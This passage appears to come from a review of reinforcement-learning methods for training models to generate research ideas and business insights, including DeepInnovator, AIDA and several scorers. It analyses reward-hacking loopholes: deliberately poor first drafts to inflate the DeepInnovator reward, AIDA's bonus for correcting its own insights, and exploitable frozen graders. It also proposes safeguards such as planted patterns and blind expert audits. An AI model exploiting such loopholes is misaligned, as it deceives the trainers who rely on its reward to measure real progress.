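Several projects already train models to produce research ideas with rewards of this kind. In Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *DeepInnovator*, a 14-billion-parameter model receives a digest of the papers that a real study cited and drafts an idea for the next study. A language model comments on the draft, and the trainee revises it. A separate scorer, Qwen-plus, compares the old and new drafts with the real study's idea and gives each a mark. The reward is the sum of the improvements:

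reward = (score 1 − score 0) + (score 2 − score 1) + … + (last score − score before it)

Keeping the commenter separate from the scorer makes it harder for the model to earn marks by echoing the comments. The length of an idea still influenced the scorer, so Fan and colleagues penalise ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000.

The reward formula has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. If the scorer is consistent, the intermediate scores cancel and the reward equals the last score minus the first, so a model can earn more by starting with a deliberately bad draft. There is no direct evidence that the model did this. But later drafts usually beating the first is weak evidence of skill at revision, because poor first drafts would produce the same result.

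Comparisons with other models avoid this problem. Nine experts in law, education and biotechnology, three fields left out of the training, compared pairs of ideas. Excluding pairs in which both ideas were bad, they judged the trained model's idea more novel than the original model's in 32 of 40 pairs. Compared with GPT-4o's ideas, the trained model's were more novel in 24 of 41 pairs, which could easily be chance, and more feasible in only 9 of 35. Training probably made the ideas seem newer, but the experts were choosing between two ideas, and nothing suggests that they searched for earlier work.

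*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* rewards the quality of research plans instead of their novelty. A program extracts a research goal and a rubric from a published paper. The rubric lists features that a good plan for that goal should have. A frozen copy of the original model uses the rubric to grade plans written by the model being trained. In a study that took 225 hours of expert time, machine-learning specialists preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. This is better evidence of improvement than a rising reward, because the experts had no part in the grading. But the grader is frozen, so a model that found a flaw in the grading during training could keep exploiting it.

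Owkin's evidence is weaker because it measures improvement with the same reward the model was trained to raise. The average reward on new questions rose from 0.47 to 0.63 after three hours of training, above the 0.57 that GPT-5 scored without this training. Owkin also found its judges less consistent on novelty than on revenue or suitability as a drug target.

Salimi and colleagues reward ideas that match papers published after the trainee's training data ended, rather than asking for a novelty score, because language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. *GIANTS* (2026) similarly gives a model two earlier papers and rewards it for predicting the insight of a later paper that built on them. The drawback is that an equally good idea gets no reward if nobody published it.

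A judge still has to decide whether an idea matches. Salimi and colleagues tested over 50 prompts and several combinations of judges on 177 cases that seven experts had labelled. With a single judge, 85% of the ideas it rewarded were real matches. With a panel of two models that debate each case and a third that decides, this rose to 100%, but the panel recognised only 30% of the real matches. The 100% is probably too optimistic, because Salimi and colleagues chose the panel's design using the same 177 cases. In a blind test on 30 open questions, experts rated the trained model's ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and the original model's 2.83. Part of that gain may arise because the trained model picked the best of ten ideas.

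A trainer could also build a specialised scorer. Xin and colleagues trained one on 19,670 pairs of ideas, labelled using peer reviews, citations and artificial examples. It picked the accepted paper's idea over the rejected one's in 67.8% of pairs, compared with 62.8% for the best of 23 alternatives. Eight of those alternatives were general reward models, the kind used to train chatbots. When one idea came from a human and the other from a language model, the general reward models agreed with experts in only 8 to 41% of cases, so training a research model on them could make its ideas worse. The new scorer also chose better than a general reward model when picking one idea from seven, but choosing among seven finished ideas tests a scorer far less than thousands of training steps would.

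### Training on patterns found in data

Published work trains models on the patterns they find in datasets, but it doesn't check whether those patterns are new to science. *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021) describes a system that learned to explore tables by choosing a series of queries. Its reward combined measures of how interesting, varied and coherent the results were. *ILAEDA* (2024) dropped such hand-made measures and trained a model to imitate existing examples of data exploration.

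The closest recent case is AIDA, an agent for business data at Alibaba's instant-delivery service. In *Towards Autonomous Business Intelligence via Data-to-Insight Discovery Agent*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to query a database with more than 200 measures, such as sales, and more than 100 ways of breaking them down. They say the problem is that too many insights are true but trivial. For example, if fewer people see a shop district in the app, the weather and a competitor's promotion may both be real causes, but an analyst wants only the causes that matter most.

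A language model therefore judges whether each insight captures an important factor. Those that do earn 1.0 if they are new, 0.7 if they correct an earlier insight, and 0.5 if they add evidence to one. Each number that doesn't appear in the query results subtracts 0.4, although a valid insight always earns at least 0.1. An invalid insight subtracts 2.0. At those rates, reporting a new insight raises the expected reward only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of being judged valid.

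"New" here means new to the current run, so AIDA can earn full marks for reporting something that every manager at the company already knows. Rewarding corrections also creates an odd incentive. An insight that the judge accepts and the agent later corrects earns up to 1.7 in total, while one that is right from the start earns 1.0, or 1.5 with added evidence. Wu and colleagues don't report that the agent exploited this. To guard against gaming, they exclude a step with an above-average reward from training if it breaks the required format or contains an invalid insight, so that neither fault is reinforced.

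Other projects cover parts of the task. Xu and colleagues and Miao and colleagues train models to analyse data, but supply the hypothesis. Agarwal and colleagues reward surprising patterns, but use the reward to steer a search and leave the model unchanged. None of these projects trains a model to choose its own patterns and rewards it only for those that pass tests of both evidence and novelty.

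### Testing the scorer before and during training

A trainer can measure many of the scorer's errors in advance by giving it cases with known answers, such as data with planted patterns. The hospital's trainer could copy the table and raise the readmission rate from 15% to 20% among 2,000 patients who take a certain pair of medicines. Nobody can have published this pattern, and the increase is more than six times the typical chance variation, so a good search should find it and a good scorer should reward it. Planting weaker patterns would show where the system starts to miss them. Miao and colleagues generate artificial datasets with medium effects, borderline effects and no effect.

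Tables with no new patterns test the opposite error. If the trainer made one by shuffling every column, it would contain pregnant men, and the AI could easily tell that it was artificial. A safer method is to shuffle only the readmissions, within groups of patients who are alike in the ways already known to matter. Any reward for a new pattern in readmissions is then a mistake.

These tables also let the trainer reward an AI for correctly reporting nothing. In real data, nobody knows whether "nothing new" is the right answer, and an AI rewarded for saying so could stop searching. Suppose half the prepared tables contain a planted pattern, the other half contain none, and each correct answer earns one point. An AI that always reports nothing averages 0.5 points per table. One that finds 80% of the planted patterns and raises a false alarm in 5% of the tables without one averages 0.875.

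To test the filter for old patterns, the trainer needs a long list of trivial and published patterns, each worded several ways and with irrelevant conditions added. The list has to be long because the funnel depends on very low error rates. If the filter rejects 60 independent examples without a mistake, the trainer can be 95% confident only that it lets through fewer than 5% of such patterns. Showing with the same confidence that it lets through fewer than 0.5% takes about 600 examples, again without a mistake.

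The trainer could test the opposite ability, recognising something new, with findings published after the scorer's training data ended. Each finding would be scored twice, once with a literature search that stops the day before publication and once with a search that includes the paper. A good scorer should call the finding new the first time and old the second. A scorer that always answers "new" would get only the first right. Xin and colleagues used both kinds of search, but on different sets of ideas.

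Prepared cases can't cover every trick that a model may learn, so the trainer also needs experts to check random samples throughout training. The experts should see rewarded and unrewarded patterns mixed together, without the scores, and search for an earlier source of each pattern. If they check 50 rewarded patterns and find 20 that are new and sound, the true share is probably between 28% and 54%. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 42% to 6%. A second language model is cheaper than experts, and *GIANTS* uses one Gemini model as the judge in training and a newer one for the final test. But a trick that works on one model may also work on another from the same developer.
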